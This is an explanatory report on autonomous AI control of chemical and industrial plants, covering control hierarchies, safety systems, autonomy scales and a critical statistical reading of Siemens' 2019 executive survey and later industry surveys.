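# Industrial executives' expectations of autonomous AI control of plant and machinery, and the consequences of failure

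## What does it mean for AI to control a plant?

Process control is the branch of engineering that keeps an industrial process, such as a chemical reaction or a power-station boiler, at the temperatures, pressures and flows it needs to run safely and profitably. Computers have done most of this work for decades, following rules that engineers wrote. Companies are now adding artificial intelligence (AI), which includes programs that derive their own rules from data and, more recently, large language models, the technology behind chatbots. When Siemens surveyed senior industrial leaders in 2019, just over half expected AI to control some of their high-value assets autonomously within five years. High-value assets are plant, equipment or machinery whose loss or stoppage would cost the owner heavily. Autonomous control means that AI changes a plant's settings without a person approving each change.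 This covers both a program that adjusts one temperature by half a degree and a program that starts up an entire factory.

A single chemical reactor can illustrate the range of AI control. Raw material flows into a stirred tank and product flows out. The reaction gives off heat, which cold water in a jacket around the tank carries away. If the cooling flow is too low, the tank warms up, which speeds up the reaction and releases still more heat. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), a digest of lessons from chemical accidents, explains that heat production rises exponentially with temperature, while heat removal rises only linearly. Once production exceeds what the cooling can remove, the reaction runs away, and temperature and pressure keep climbing. The most common cause is failure of the cooling system. Safety therefore depends heavily on who or what sets the flow of cooling water.

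### From the valve to the safety system

The lowest level of a plant's control system consists of sensors, which measure conditions such as temperature and flow, and actuators, such as valves and motors, which change them. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes how a control loop connects the two. The sensor sends its measurement to a controller, which compares it with a target value, called the set point, and commands the actuator to move. If the set point for cooling water is 20 cubic metres an hour and the sensor reads 18, the controller opens the valve a little. The controller usually follows a simple rule, moving the valve in proportion to the error (the gap between the measurement and the set point) and adding a further amount that builds up for as long as the error lasts.

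Engineers often use one loop to adjust the set point of another. In the reactor, a second loop measures the temperature in the tank and adjusts the set point of the cooling-flow loop, raising it when the tank runs hot. The operator then only has to choose a temperature.

This works only while the valve can open further. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, simulate a reactor of this kind in which deposits slowly foul the cooling surfaces. The cooling valve gradually opens to compensate. Once it is fully open, cooling alone cannot hold the temperature, and the remedy is to feed the reactor more slowly. The temperature loop cannot do this because it does not control the feed.

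The slower layers above make choices of that sort. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes the usual hierarchy. At the top, an optimiser picks the most profitable set points every few hours or days. Beneath it, a supervisory controller steers the plant towards them, usually by model predictive control, which uses a mathematical model to predict the plant's behaviour a short way ahead and chooses the moves with the best predicted results. The loops at the bottom repeat at intervals ranging from a few milliseconds to a few minutes. An optimiser might find that running the reactor two degrees hotter is more profitable. It would not move the cooling valve directly, but its decision would leave the valve with less spare capacity.

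These computers and loops make up the basic control system, which runs the plant in normal operation. Operators supervise it from screens, where they can change set points or take over by hand. Much of their job is handling what the automation cannot. When a severe disturbance, worn equipment or a failed instrument breaks the assumptions behind the automatic layers, the plant falls back on alarms and manual action (Alhazmi, 2026, *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*). Borghesan, Zagorowska and Mercangöz write in *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems* that process and energy companies automated earlier and further than most, but that human judgement still plays a critical part in running their plants.

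The safety system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and its only task is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. On the reactor, it might be a second thermometer wired to a valve that cuts off the feed at 120 °C, whatever the basic control system is doing. Designers keep the two systems separate so that a failure in one does not disable the other. Historically they were not connected, but NIST notes that some modern designs let them exchange data and that some vendors put both in a single device. The separation matters for AI because a program that sets the cooling flow too low need not cause an accident, provided that the safety system works and the program cannot access it.

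### What changes when nobody wrote the rule

Nothing described so far needs AI. *Autonomous Operation*, by the Japanese control-system maker Yokogawa, dates digital control to the 1970s and lists predictive control and process simulation among the industry's established tools. An ordinary temperature loop changes the cooling flow all day without human approval. It differs from AI because an engineer chose its rule, can read it, and can predict what the loop will do.

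With machine learning, an algorithm derives the rule from data. An engineer might give it two years of reactor records and let it work out which cooling flow suits each combination of feed, temperature and weather. The result may well beat the hand-written rule, because it can capture interactions that the simple formula leaves out. But nobody can check it just by reading it, so engineers struggle to diagnose its errors, and it loses accuracy as the process drifts away from the conditions in its training data. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, lists both problems.

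The effect of the learned rule also depends on which part of the control system it replaces. According to *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, it can replace the optimiser and supply set points, or replace the predictive controller and supply the moment-to-moment response. On the reactor, if an AI chooses the temperature, the temperature loop still controls the cooling water, but if it chooses the cooling flow, it replaces that loop and its mistakes directly change the flow through the jacket.

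A language model can take in alarms, operating procedures and equipment lists and propose a response to a fault for which nobody wrote a rule, which is work that operators now do. Vyas and colleagues consider it useful for this but unsuitable as a direct controller, because it may name equipment that does not exist or ignore a valve's limits. Developers also tend to build some randomness into these models, so the same readings can produce different answers. According to CISA guidance, companies typically use predictive models in the operating layers of a plant and language models in the business systems above them. CISA adds that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

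### Who approves the change

Suppose the reactor's AI calculates that the cooling flow can drop from 20 to 17 cubic metres an hour to save pumping costs, but it is wrong because fouling has begun. The consequences depend on how much authority the plant's owner has given the AI.

If the AI only advises, the number 17 appears on a screen and the operator decides what to do, so the mistake does harm only if someone acts on it. CISA calls such systems passive and suggests that plants put the recommendations through their existing procedure for approving changes.

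If the AI acts after approval, the software prepares the change and the operator presses a button to release it. In principle, this is nearly as safe as AI that only gives advice, but much depends on whether the operator keeps checking proposals after a long run of good ones. The same guidance warns that reliance on AI can erode both oversight and manual skill.

Where the AI acts within fixed limits, nobody presses a button. Engineers decide in advance which settings the program may change, how far and how fast, and then let it run. They might forbid any cooling flow below 19, and the change to 17 would fail. Alhazmi built a strict version of this for a language model supervising a simulated chemical plant:

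- The model could move nine set points within bounds, switch on control loops that engineers had prepared, start one of four ready-made procedures, or order a controlled shutdown. It could not command a valve.
- A checking program screened every proposal against the fixed limits. For changes to set points and loops it also simulated the next six hours, and it rejected any that would cause an emergency shutdown or bring one forward.
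- After a rejection the model had one chance to revise its proposal. If that failed too, nothing changed.
- Decisions came at least fifteen minutes apart, with no more than twelve in 48 hours.

Vyas and colleagues use a similar checker and state that their language model never holds "execution authority". This is true in that the model's output cannot reach the plant unchecked. But the checker is software, and no person approves the individual change, so this is autonomous control by the definition given earlier. Two people could honestly describe the same installation differently, one saying that the AI only makes proposals and the other that it runs the reactor.

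An AI that acts alone has no such envelope and no operator standing by. If it set the wrong cooling flow on the reactor, only the safety system could prevent a runaway. CISA tells owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, because trouble can escalate before operators notice it. It also tells them to make sure that any process under AI control can revert to conventional automation or manual control. For the reactor, that would mean keeping the old temperature loop ready to resume control of the cooling water.

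### Yokogawa's scale of autonomy

Several companies have tried to put these arrangements on a numbered scale. *The autonomous industrial plant* (Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues, 2020) proposed six levels for industry, an idea borrowed from the standard for self-driving cars. Yokogawa's scale also has six. The definitions below combine Yokogawa's *What is IA2IA?* with the shorter wording in its 2020 survey report, *The Outlook for the Shift to Industrial Autonomy*. The last column applies each level to the reactor.

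| Level | Name | Definition | On the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | Humans control the facility at all times | The operator reads a thermometer and turns the cooling valve |
| 1 | Semi-automated | Humans and automation share the work | A loop holds the cooling flow; the operator does the rest |
| 2 | Automated | Automation runs most of production; humans answer for safety and deal with anything abnormal | Loops hold temperature, level and feed; the operator deals with fouling |
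| 3 | Semi-autonomous | Some components learn and adapt; humans coordinate them with the ordinary automation | AI chooses the cooling flow; the operator fits the reactor to the rest of the plant |
| 4 | Autonomous orchestration | Most assets run autonomously and in step with one another under certain conditions; outside those, operators take control | AI coordinates the reactor with its neighbours and hands over when conditions change |
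| 5 | Autonomous operations | No human interaction, with autonomy extending to supply-chain partners | AI runs everything from ordering raw material to recovering from faults |

The important step is from level 2 to level 3. The trade magazine PTQ (2025) labels everything below this step automation and everything above it autonomy. According to Control Global's *Industrial autonomy*, the operator leads and the system assists up to level 2, while at levels 3 and 4 the system leads and the operator assists. Yokogawa calls level 5 "highly idealized". Level 5 would also make the AI responsible for all safety-critical functions, which is hard to reconcile with the principle of a separate safety system. ACHEMA's *From control loop to learning system*, a trend report from the chemical industry's trade fair, upholds that principle even for autonomous plants.

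The same level number can mean different things on different scales. The consultancy ARC Advisory Group has its own scale, also from 0 to 5, which Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* summarises. At ARC's level 3, automation recognises defined abnormal conditions and corrects them within programmed limits. An example of level 4 is switching to standby equipment when a pump fails and notifying the operator. Neither requires learning. A reactor with a spare cooling pump and a few lines of conventional logic to start it could count as level 4 on ARC's scale and level 2 on Yokogawa's. Yokogawa's level 3 is itself loosely defined, since the version in PTQ describes applications that monitor equipment and help workers make better decisions, which sounds a lot like advice.

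### From one set point to a whole plant

A level also doesn't specify how much of the plant it covers. ARC Advisory Group points out that units and lines on one site are likely to be at different levels, so a single figure for a plant is at best an average.

Installations that could be described as "AI controls the plant" differ widely in how much the AI controls. At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, the chemical company ENEOS Materials gave an AI controller one distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by boiling point. Chemical Processing reports that operators had been adjusting two of the column's valves by hand because the existing controls could not manage them well. At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI programs run a whole treatment step, continuously adjusting temperature, solvent concentration and circulation rates to strip hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide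 from natural gas. On a polyester line at Covestro's site in Dormagen, Germany, the AI manages the entire workflow from accepting the order through production to logistics, according to ACHEMA.

Those descriptions barely cover start-up and shutdown, which are harder to control than steady running. A controller that trims a set point relies on the plant already being in a known condition and staying near it. Starting the reactor from cold means filling it, heating it until the reaction begins, then switching to cooling as the reaction starts to supply its own heat. The order and timing of these steps matter as much as any single value. If the cooling fails or starts late while the tank still holds a lot of unreacted material, the temperature rises in proportion to the amount of that material. The European Commission warns that the heat can then set off a second reaction, in which the contents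 decompose and release more heat. Axel Lorenz, who heads Siemens's process automation business, told Chemical Processing that a good early candidate for autonomy is software that recognises a state such as start-up and carries out the established procedure for it. He described systems that safely move a plant between operating modes to get better results, rather than only tuning it within one mode, as something for the future.

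## What did industrial executives expect in 2019?

In 2019 the German engineering group Siemens and its research partner, Longitude, surveyed 515 senior leaders of industrial organisations about AI. Siemens' *Next-Gen Industrial AI*, published in 2020, reports that 54% of respondents expected an AI system to control some of their organisation's high-value assets autonomously within five years, and 44% expected one to control machines that could injure or kill. *Prepared for take-off*, Siemens' summary of the answers from transport companies, gives the fieldwork dates as July to September 2019, so the five years ended in September 2024.

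### Who answered

Every respondent worked for an organisation with annual revenue of at least $100 million, and was either a C-suite executive (such as a chief executive or finance director), someone who reported directly to one, or a manager one level below that. They also had to be responsible for, involved in or knowledgeable about their organisation's existing or planned use of AI. Siemens acknowledged that this probably made the sample more enthusiastic about AI than industrial leaders in general. Respondents' jobs ranged from engineering and operations to finance, IT and sales, so some may have known little about how a plant's control system works.

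Siemens divided them into four sectors, whose names can mislead. (The head counts below follow from the percentages that Siemens published.)

- **Energy**, with 117 respondents, meant electricity. Power generators employed 96 of them, or 82%, and grid companies the other 21. Oil refineries and gas-processing plants were not part of it.
- **Manufacturing** had 158. Siemens' *Next-Gen AI Manufacturing/Industrial Sector* puts 102 of them in businesses such as cars, electronics and food, and 45 in heavy industry, a group that lumps chemicals together with metals, textiles and paper. Nine came from pharmaceuticals and life sciences, and two from agriculture and mining.
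- **Urban infrastructure** had 118, mostly from construction, building management, public bodies, and professional services such as engineering and architecture. Nine worked for data centres and similar facilities. Only two came from water supply, sewage treatment or flood defence.
- **Transport** had 122, of whom 90 worked in roads, railways, airports or public transport, 30 in logistics and two in shipping and ports.

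Chemical companies, the most likely owners of a reactor like the one described earlier, are therefore somewhere among the 45 respondents from heavy industry. The survey provides a fair amount of information about power stations but almost none about waterworks.

Of the respondents, 148 were in Europe, 124 in Asia-Pacific, 122 in the United States and Canada, and the remaining 121 in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa.

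Siemens defined AI loosely, as methods that perform tasks normally requiring functions of human intelligence "such as learning, judging, and problem-solving". It said it was following business usage rather than technical convention. Given that definition, some respondents may have counted the predictive controllers their plants already had, even where an engineer had built the model by hand. They were probably not thinking of language models, because the survey took place three years before ChatGPT. Siemens described the industrial AI of the time as mostly finding patterns in large volumes of a single type of data, such as readings from one machine.

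### High-value assets

Respondents considered the statement that, within the next five years, an AI system would autonomously control "some of my organization's high-value assets". The word "some" sets a low bar, because an executive at a cement company could agree whether they expected AI to run one kiln out of twenty or all of them.

The meaning of "autonomously" is less clear, because Siemens published a definition of AI but not of autonomous control. According to a Siemens infographic on urban infrastructure, another survey question described an AI model that would "autonomously manage" valuable equipment in remote places, with human oversight from a control centre. Respondents therefore had reason to think that AI could be autonomous while people watched it. They could have agreed with the statement about high-value assets whether they pictured software adjusting two valves on a distillation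 column or an unattended power station. On Yokogawa's scale, the valve software might be at level 3 and the power station at level 5.

Siemens itself stretched the wording in *AI in the Energy Industry*, another infographic. It reports that fewer than half of energy respondents thought their organisations likely to give AI "full control of any high-value assets", but the statement printed beside that sentence mentions autonomous control of some assets, which is a good deal less.

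The survey's other statements used a five-point scale with "neutral" in the middle. If this one did too, some of the 46% who did not agree may have had no view, so they cannot all be counted as expecting AI not to take control. Siemens also did not publish how sure the 54% were. That group may include both executives who thought the change slightly more likely than not and executives who had already signed a contract for it.

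Taken at face value, though, the answers are a testable forecast that by September 2024 AI would control at least one valuable asset at about half of companies like these. That would have been a large change from 2019. The closest measure of the starting point is the 32% of respondents who were already getting a major or moderate benefit from AI that optimised systems, machines and processes automatically. By 2022, 74% expected to be getting that benefit. But 46% said the only AI available to their organisation was narrow and inflexible, and just 42% said they had moved easily from pilot projects to full-scale use.

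### Machines that could injure or kill

Fewer respondents, 44%, expected AI to control machines that could cause injury or death. Siemens did not report how many people agreed with both statements. The two groups must overlap a good deal, because machines such as steam turbines and rolling mills are both expensive and dangerous. The percentages alone don't prove any overlap, since 54% and 44% add up to less than 100%.

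Among energy executives, 48% (56 people) expected AI to control assets that could injure or kill through error or accident, and 46% (54 people) expected it to control high-value assets. The difference of two people is too small to show that energy companies were readier to hand over dangerous equipment than valuable equipment.

The two figures were further apart among the other 398 respondents. Subtracting the energy answers from the totals leaves about 56% who expected AI to control high-value assets and 43% who expected it to control dangerous machines. This may be because the expensive equipment in a power station is usually dangerous too, whereas a data centre's cooling system would be very expensive to lose but is unlikely to kill anyone.

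### Sectors and regions

Expectations about high-value assets varied by sector and even more by region. The table shows each group's share and its margin of sampling error.

| Group | Respondents | Expected AI to control some high-value assets | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 515 | 54% | ±4 |
| Energy | 117 | 46% | ±9 |
| Urban infrastructure | 118 | 63% | ±9 |
| Manufacturing and transport together (derived) | 280 | about 54% | ±6 |
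| North America | 122 | 39% | ±9 |
| Europe | 148 | 55% | ±8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 124 | 60% | ±9 |
| Latin America, Middle East and Africa together (derived) | 121 | about 62% | ±9 |

Siemens printed no separate asset figure for manufacturing or transport, but simple subtraction gives one for the two combined:

- 54% of 515 is about 278 people.
- 46% of the 117 in energy is 54 people, and 63% of the 118 in infrastructure is 74.
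- 278 − 54 − 74 = 150 people, out of the 280 in manufacturing and transport.
- 150 ÷ 280 = 54%, to the nearest whole number.

This assumes that Siemens counted every answer equally, as it mentions no weighting. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true figure could also be 53%. Manufacturing and transport leaders may have answered differently. For example, the combined result would be the same if 95 manufacturers (60%) and 55 transport leaders (45%) had agreed. The figure for Latin America, the Middle East and Africa comes from the same kind of subtraction but is less precise, because it is affected by rounding in three regions, and could be anywhere from 59% to 64%.

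Siemens suggests that infrastructure leaders had much higher expectations than energy leaders because they were better prepared. They reported lower barriers to AI, and 45% already had a major or moderate benefit from automatic optimisation, compared with 30% in manufacturing and 22% in energy. Among energy respondents, 85% named resistance to change as a major or moderate barrier, the highest figure for any barrier in that sector, and 83% named safety risks. The corresponding figures for infrastructure were 66% and 64%. The equipment each group owns may matter as much as how prepared it is, since handing over control of a building's air conditioning is less alarming than handing over control of a boiler.

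Expectations were lower in North America than in the other regions. Without its 122 respondents, the overall figure would rise from 54% to between 58% and 59%. Yet North Americans were about as willing as respondents in Asia-Pacific to trust an AI model in the survey's hypothetical scenarios, so doubts about the technology don't explain their low expectations well. Siemens pointed to conditions inside their companies. Resistance to change held back 83% of them, compared with 72% in Asia-Pacific, and they made less use of off-the-shelf AI (12% compared with 22%). On that reading, North American executives thought AI could do the job but expected their own organisations to be slow to allow it.

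The differences between sectors may also partly reflect differences between regions, or vice versa. Siemens did not show how the sectors were spread across the regions. If an unusual number of the power companies were North American, that could explain some of the caution in the energy sector or in North America.

### How much of this could be chance?

Another 515 executives, chosen in the same way, would have given slightly different answers. Statisticians measure this effect with the margin of error, for which AAPOR (2016), the American Association for Public Opinion Research, gives the classical formula:

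margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people asked. The factor 1.96 makes the margin wide enough to include the true value in 95 surveys out of 100. For the whole sample, p is 0.54 and n is 515, so the margin is 4.3 percentage points either way. For the 117 people in energy, it is 9 points.

The headline result therefore runs from just under 50% to 58%. "More than half" is accurate for the respondents, but the survey supports only "about half" for industrial leaders in general. For the 44% who expected AI to control dangerous machines, the range is 40% to 48%, all of it below half. For energy the range is 37% to 55%, so Siemens' remark that fewer than half of energy respondents expected to hand over high-value assets may not hold for the sector as a whole.

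The margin of error for the gap between energy and infrastructure is wider than for either sector alone, because chance affects both figures. It is √(9.0² + 8.7²), or 12.5 points. The gap is 17 points, so it is unlikely to be an accident of who happened to answer. If the two sectors were really identical, a gap that large would appear in roughly one survey in a hundred. But Siemens published figures for only two of the four sectors. If these were the highest and the lowest, a gap that large would appear by chance in closer to one survey in twenty, which is still fairly good evidence of a real difference.

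Siemens compared the 46% for energy with the 54% for all industries, which include energy. The figure for respondents outside energy was 56%, a gap of ten points with a margin of error of ten, so the result is borderline. The regional gaps are clearer for North America, which trailed Asia-Pacific by 21 points and Europe by 16, each with a margin of error of about 12. The five-point gap between Europe and Asia-Pacific could easily be due to chance.

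All these margins are minimums. The formula assumes a simple random sample, in which everyone in the population has an equal chance of selection. AAPOR warns that real surveys seldom meet that condition, so the classical margin is often too small. Siemens' notes on its method give no margin of error, and they do not explain how Longitude found the 515 or whether it selected them at random. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), the current standard for American survey researchers, would require both explanations. For a sample recruited without random selection, it allows researchers to report a measure of precision only with a detailed account of the statistical model behind it. Otherwise they must state that they provide none and explain how the method may affect their conclusions. The margins in the table are therefore useful for ruling out differences too small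 to mean anything, such as energy's 48% against 46%. They cannot show that a result holds for industry as a whole, because they leave out any error from whom Longitude approached and who agreed to take part.

### What executives expected AI to do for safety

The same executives were generally optimistic about safety. When asked what would happen as AI drove more sophisticated automation in their industry, 52% expected safer workplaces, 22% expected more hazardous ones, and 26% were neutral. Siemens asked about eight effects, including profit margins, innovation and employment, and workplace safety had the largest share of positive answers. Energy respondents were slightly more optimistic, with 56% expecting safer workplaces and 23% expecting more hazardous ones.

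Unlike the questions about control, this one had no deadline and was about the respondent's industry rather than their own organisation. An executive could consistently believe that AI would make power stations safer in the long run and that it should not be running the company's turbines by 2024.

Of the whole sample, 44% said that AI had already prevented safety incidents. Coincidentally, the same percentage expected AI to control dangerous machines. AI can prevent an incident without controlling anything, for example by warning that a bearing is about to fail, so the first figure is weak evidence of how much control companies had handed over.

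Executives may also have given AI too much credit for preventing accidents. Among energy respondents, 42% said that AI had prevented safety incidents at their organisations, but only 26% listed safety monitoring or incident prevention among their current uses of AI. Both answers could be true if AI bought for another purpose also prevented accidents. Maintenance forecasting is a likely example, and 28% of energy respondents used AI for it. Alternatively, some executives may have credited AI on little evidence, which is easy to do when the accidents did not happen.

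In 2019, 75% of survey respondents also called safety risks a major or moderate barrier to their progress with AI, and 41% expected them to be one in 2022. Respondents expected all eleven barriers in the survey to shrink, so the fall reflects general optimism as much as confidence about safety. They expected data problems, for example, to drop from 73% to 31%. They expected safety risks to fall less steeply than most barriers and to be the second most common in 2022, behind cybersecurity at 46%.

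Together, the answers imply that the barriers would come down by 2022 and that AI would control something valuable at about half of the companies by 2024. However, two in five respondents expected safety still to be holding them back in 2022.

### How the trade press retold the result

The meaning of the 54% figure had changed by the time the survey reached a wider readership. In *Artificial Intelligence will Power Most Factories and Facilities*, McKendrick (2021) wrote on the technology site RTInsights that more than half of leaders "in the manufacturing and utilities sector" expected AI to control high-value assets such as industrial plants, equipment and machines.

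Manufacturing and energy supplied 275 of the 515 respondents, so nearly half of the sample came from elsewhere. Fewer than half of the energy respondents agreed with the statement, and Siemens had not published a figure for manufacturing. McKendrick's sentence could still be true if at least 84 of the 158 manufacturers, or 53%, agreed. That is entirely possible, but nobody outside Siemens and Longitude could have checked it. The headline went further, turning a belief that AI will control some of a company's assets into a prediction that it will power most factories. The article's second paragraph gives the finding correctly.

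Energynomics' *Would you trust the algorithm?* (2021), from a Romanian energy news site, opens with a similar generalization. It lists industrial facilities, machinery and critical infrastructure, and reports that more than half of business leaders expect AI to control "them". The qualification "some of their organization's high-value assets" comes several paragraphs later. The article's title is also a heading on *Are you ready for next-gen industrial AI?*, the web page where Siemens offers the survey for download, so the wording may have started with Siemens.

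Both articles also repeated the five-year horizon without giving the survey's date. A reader in 2021 would have concluded that the executives meant 2026, but they had answered in the summer of 2019 and meant 2024.

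## What do later surveys add, and how far can they be trusted?

Later surveys used their sponsors' own questions, so we can't compare their results with the 2019 figure to tell whether the share of executives expecting AI control has risen or fallen from 54%. But they covered industries that Siemens had left out, such as oil refining, and some asked how much autonomy companies already had.

### Forecasts of autonomous plants

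The boldest forecast came within a year of the Siemens survey. In June and July 2020, the research company Omdia surveyed 504 decision-makers in the process industries for Yokogawa, and Yokogawa (2020) announced that 64% expected autonomous operations by 2030. In the accompanying report, that figure refers to level 5, the top of its scale, which 1% said their company had reached in 2020 and 19% expected to reach by 2023. Among refiners, 74% expected to reach it by 2030.

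Yokogawa announced that 64% of respondents expected autonomy "in their primary operations", but wrote in its report that they expected level 5, which leaves nothing for people to do. A refinery that ran its main units without people but kept crews for start-ups and tanker loading would meet only the first description. The announcement's headline also described 64% of respondents as two-thirds of companies, although several respondents may work for the same company.

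Omdia ran a follow-up survey in September 2021 with 534 respondents from 390 companies. Yokogawa's *The Acceleration of Industrial Autonomy and Its Impact on Sustainable Manufacturing* shows what respondents thought autonomy was, but contains no new forecast for level 5. Of the respondents, 58% chose extensive automation that augments human tasks and helps people make decisions, only 29% chose "a self-governing system" needing little or no human intervention, and 12% saw autonomy as a natural extension of their digital projects.

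Respondents also predicted how autonomy would affect eight jobs, including control room operator and shift supervisor. For each job, no more than 8% thought autonomy would reduce or eliminate the need for it. Yet a plant at level 5 would have little need for a control room operator. The answers suggest that many executives who predicted full autonomy meant something less than that. They don't strictly contradict the 2020 forecast, because the two samples differed and the question about jobs had no deadline.

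The later survey closest to Siemens' original question is an American and European survey of 216 senior manufacturing leaders, from the Indian IT company Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Amazon's cloud business. TCS's *AI will be key driver for margin gains in 2026*, published in December 2025, reports that 74% expected AI agents to manage between 11% and 50% of routine production decisions by 2028. Smart Industry's *Study* adds that the agents would do so "without human approval", which would make this autonomous control, but TCS's own announcement does not include that phrase.

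A "routine production decision" might be a change to a reactor's temperature or the choice of which order to run next. The range is also very wide, since an agent that makes one decision in nine has a much smaller role than one that makes half of them. Only 21% of the same leaders said their companies were fully ready for AI. At least 53% of the sample (74 minus 21) therefore expected agents to make some of these decisions within about three years but did not describe their companies as fully ready.

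TCS surveyed another 300 manufacturing executives in 2026, this time about "physical AI". Computer Weekly's *Physical AI now mainstream as manufacturers scale AI implementation* reports that 75% expected it to have a significant or transformational impact on assembly and manufacturing. Physical AI could have a large impact without being in control, so this result is little evidence of whether executives expect AI or people to make the decisions.

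### Companies' ratings of themselves

In 2026 the French equipment maker Schneider Electric instead asked companies how autonomous they already were. With the polling company Censuswide and the consultancy Development Economics, it surveyed 400 senior people in energy and chemicals across 12 countries. According to Control Global's *Energy, chemicals industries race to fully automate*, respondents rated their organisations at an average of 3.52 out of 5 on the ARC Advisory Group scale and aimed to reach 4.02 by 2030. At level 4 of that scale, people still do the repairs and resets.

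Gwenaelle Avice Huet, an executive vice president at Schneider, gave these averages as percentages. Organisations "already report operating at 70% autonomy", she said, and plan to reach 80%. The 70% figure comes from dividing 3.52 by 5, which treats the levels as quantities when they are only ranks. Level 4 is more autonomous than level 2, but not necessarily twice as autonomous, and the step from 4 to 5 may be far harder than the step from 1 to 2.

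Averaging the ranks also hides how companies differ. Take ten plants:

- If five are at level 3 and five at level 4, the average is 3.5 and none of them is fully autonomous.
- If seven are at level 5 and three at level 0, the average is again 3.5, but most of them run themselves.

Both groups would count as 70% autonomous under Schneider's method. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. Jenkins describes a range from 0 to 5 in *From ‘automated’ to ‘autonomous’*, while Control Global calls the scale a five-step hierarchy. If the lowest possible answer was 1, the same average would be 63% of the way up the scale, since (3.52 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.63.

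Gas Processing News' *Schneider Electric global study shows energy industry ramping up investment in autonomous* (2026) reports from the same survey that close to a third of operations were already fully autonomous, and that almost half would be by 2030. If this means that about 32% of respondents placed their organisations at level 5, the other 68% must have averaged (3.52 − 0.32 × 5) ÷ 0.68, or 2.8. On that reading, "70% autonomy" describes neither the large minority that claimed full autonomy nor the remaining companies, which averaged just under level 3.

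The share of organisations claiming full autonomy also varied greatly between countries. Automation Magazine reports that 8% of British organisations described themselves as fully autonomous, the lowest share of any country, and that 36% aimed to be within five years. Every British percentage in the article, from 8% to 76%, is a multiple of four, which is what a sample of 25 people would produce. In that case, the 8% would be two people, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%. British companies may well be behind, but a sample that small would be weak evidence for ranking countries.

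Rockwell Automation, an American maker of control equipment, used a vaguer measure. In its *State of Smart Manufacturing Report*, 34% of operations are "AI-augmented" today, and manufacturers expect 54% to be by 2030. The survey was large, with 1,560 respondents in 17 countries, according to the company's *90% of Manufacturers Say Digital Transformation Is Now Essential*. But an operation where AI predicts bearing failures could count as augmented even if people make every adjustment. The figures therefore show how widely companies use AI, but very little about how much control they give it.

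### Projects, opinions and plans for failure

S&P Global (2026) defines autonomy more clearly, and its figures describe projects that companies had already paid for. Its 451 Research unit surveyed IT and business staff at utilities and oil and gas companies. These companies had designed about a quarter of the AI projects funded in the previous year to be fully autonomous, meaning that AI would eventually act without human intervention. Another 25% were to be conditionally autonomous, with AI acting under predefined conditions or rules.

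Both kinds would count as autonomous control under the definition used for plants. But S&P counted all types of AI projects, and the most common general uses were summarisation (78% of companies), data management (66%) and data visualisation (66%). Software that files invoices by itself would be fully autonomous by S&P's definition, so the share of projects that give AI control of equipment could be much smaller than a quarter.

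Companies had terminated 34% of the projects begun in the previous year, compared with 26% across all industries. The 34% includes 9% that they withdrew after deployment. Another 37% were running successfully, so of the 46% known to have gone live, companies had already withdrawn about one in five. S&P did not separate the autonomous projects from the others, so autonomous projects may have failed more or less often.

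Siemens returned to the subject in *Smarter grids, smarter decisions* (2025), based on a survey of 1,400 executives, 241 of whom worked in energy. Among the energy respondents, 63% believed that the benefits of autonomous systems in power grids outweigh the costs, and 62% said their region was ready for them. Each figure has a margin of error of at least six points. Unlike the 2019 survey, this one included companies with as few as 50 employees, and these two questions were about grids in general rather than the respondent's own equipment.

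More than three in five also agreed that regulation was blocking progress towards autonomous grids. Since 62% called their region ready, at least a fifth of respondents must have held both views. They may have meant that the technology was ready and the rules were not. Siemens' own example of grid autonomy is also limited. Thomas Kiessling, chief technology officer of its infrastructure business, described "autonomous zones" where software reroutes power around an overloaded line, but added that "operators still approve suggestions". The equivalent on a chemical reactor would be AI that acts after approval, one step short of autonomous control.

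Cisco, which makes networking equipment, asked a broader question and got more positive answers. In its *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026), 84% of just over 175 decision-makers said the benefits of AI outweigh any potential risks, and 62% said they were deploying it across multiple sites or at full scale. Cisco did not ask how much AI was allowed to do without approval. Half of the respondents worked in renewable energy and only 3%, about five people, in water and wastewater, so waterworks remain as poorly covered as they were in 2019.

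The accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton asked manufacturers how they had prepared for failure, a subject the other sponsors largely ignored. In its *Manufacturing insights* (2026), 62% were focusing AI on their operations, but only 7% had a tested plan for responding to an AI incident. Only 12% were confident of passing an independent audit of how they govern AI, compared with 22% across industries. The 7% figure is low even allowing for the 48% of manufacturers who were still only piloting AI. However, an "AI incident" could be a chatbot leaking a customer list, and a plant with no AI plan may still have excellent emergency procedures for its boilers, although those procedures may not cover a controller that keeps running and makes plausible but wrong changes.

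### Which results are comparable?

The table groups the results by the subject of the question. Siemens' 2019 result is included for reference.

| Subject of the question | Sponsor and survey year | Respondents | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future control by AI | Siemens, 2019 | 515 industrial leaders | 54% expected AI to control some high-value assets within five years |
| Future control by AI | TCS and Amazon, 2025 | 216 manufacturing leaders | 74% expected AI agents to manage 11–50% of routine production decisions by 2028 |
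| Future level of autonomy | Yokogawa, 2020 | 504 decision-makers in process industries | Full autonomy: 1% in 2020, 19% by 2023, 64% by 2030 |
| Present and future level of autonomy | Schneider Electric, 2026 (Control Global) | 400 senior people in energy and chemicals | 3.52 out of 5 now; 4.02 by 2030 |
| Present use of autonomy | Yokogawa, 2021 | 534 people at plant owners and their suppliers | 51% extending autonomy across several sites or functions |
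| Present and future use of AI | Rockwell Automation, 2026 | 1,560 people in manufacturing | 34% of operations "AI-augmented"; 54% by 2030 |
| Design and fate of AI projects | S&P Global, 2026 | Utilities, oil and gas (number not given) | About a quarter designed as fully autonomous; 34% of projects terminated |
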